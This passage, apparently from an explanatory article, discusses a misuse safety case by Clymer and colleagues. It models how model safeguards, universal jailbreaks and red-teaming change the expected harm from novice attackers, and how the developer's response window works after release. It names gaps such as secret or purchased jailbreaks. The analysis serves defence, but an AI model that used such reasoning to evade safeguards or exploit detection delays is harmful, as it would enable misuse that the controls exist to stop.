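where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for someone with no AI model and for someone whose model has no safeguards. To get the curve for a model with safeguards, the developer delays the second curve by the time spent on evasion. If r requests take r/Q days of work without safeguards, at Q requests a day, and getting them past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

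p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model at all.

For example, suppose people make 100 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success if the person gets 90 requests answered and no chance otherwise. Without safeguards, a person can get three requests answered a day and finish in 30 days. If 40% of people would persist that long, there are two successes a year. If getting past the safeguards adds a day to each request, the project takes 120 days. If only 4% of people would persist that long, successes fall to 0.2 a year.

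A universal jailbreak changes the result even if it is hard to find. If finding one takes 30 days and every request then succeeds at once, the project takes 60 days. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, the project takes 30 days again and the expected number of successes returns to two. The main advantage of measuring effort is that it shows these differences, which a miss rate averaged over all attempts would hide.

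### How well the safety case holds up

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. The assumptions are that novices need at least two weeks to succeed, that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, and that these attempts are spread evenly and independent of one another. The others are that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day.

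Independence matters less here than it does for layered safeguards, because expected harm is a sum of averages, which doesn't depend on correlation. A shared jailbreak is still a problem because it lowers the evasion time for everyone who hears of it. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed looks weaker, since a capable model might encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't, and the developer would have to guess how many. The assumption about time could also fail if a model corrected mistakes that a novice would never have noticed, however long they worked.

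Measuring effort doesn't remove the sampling problem either. Suppose 20 red-teamers each spend a month on the safeguards and none finds a universal jailbreak. The upper bound on the share of similarly skilled attackers who would find one in a month is still 14%. Clymer and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring red-teamers to be more skilled than the novices, well paid for success and free of any financial stake in the release. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so the argument doesn't cover well-funded groups. It also doesn't cover a novice who obtains an expert's jailbreak, unless the red team can find or buy it too.

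That is one reason testing continues after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and updates the risk estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the permitted limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues check this deadline by simulating a sudden universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. In their example, annual risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to use the answers to cause harm.

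The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month starts only when someone notices it, so the developer has about two months to discover a jailbreak that attackers may be keeping secret. The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs, and Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They warn that choosing cautious values for every input could lead to false alarms about risk and burden companies for no benefit.

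The argument works best for harms that take a novice months of work and many answered requests. If a few answers can cause serious damage within days, the developer can't respond in time, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open. An attack on a computer network may need only one working exploit, so the developer again has to show a very low miss rate for each attempt.
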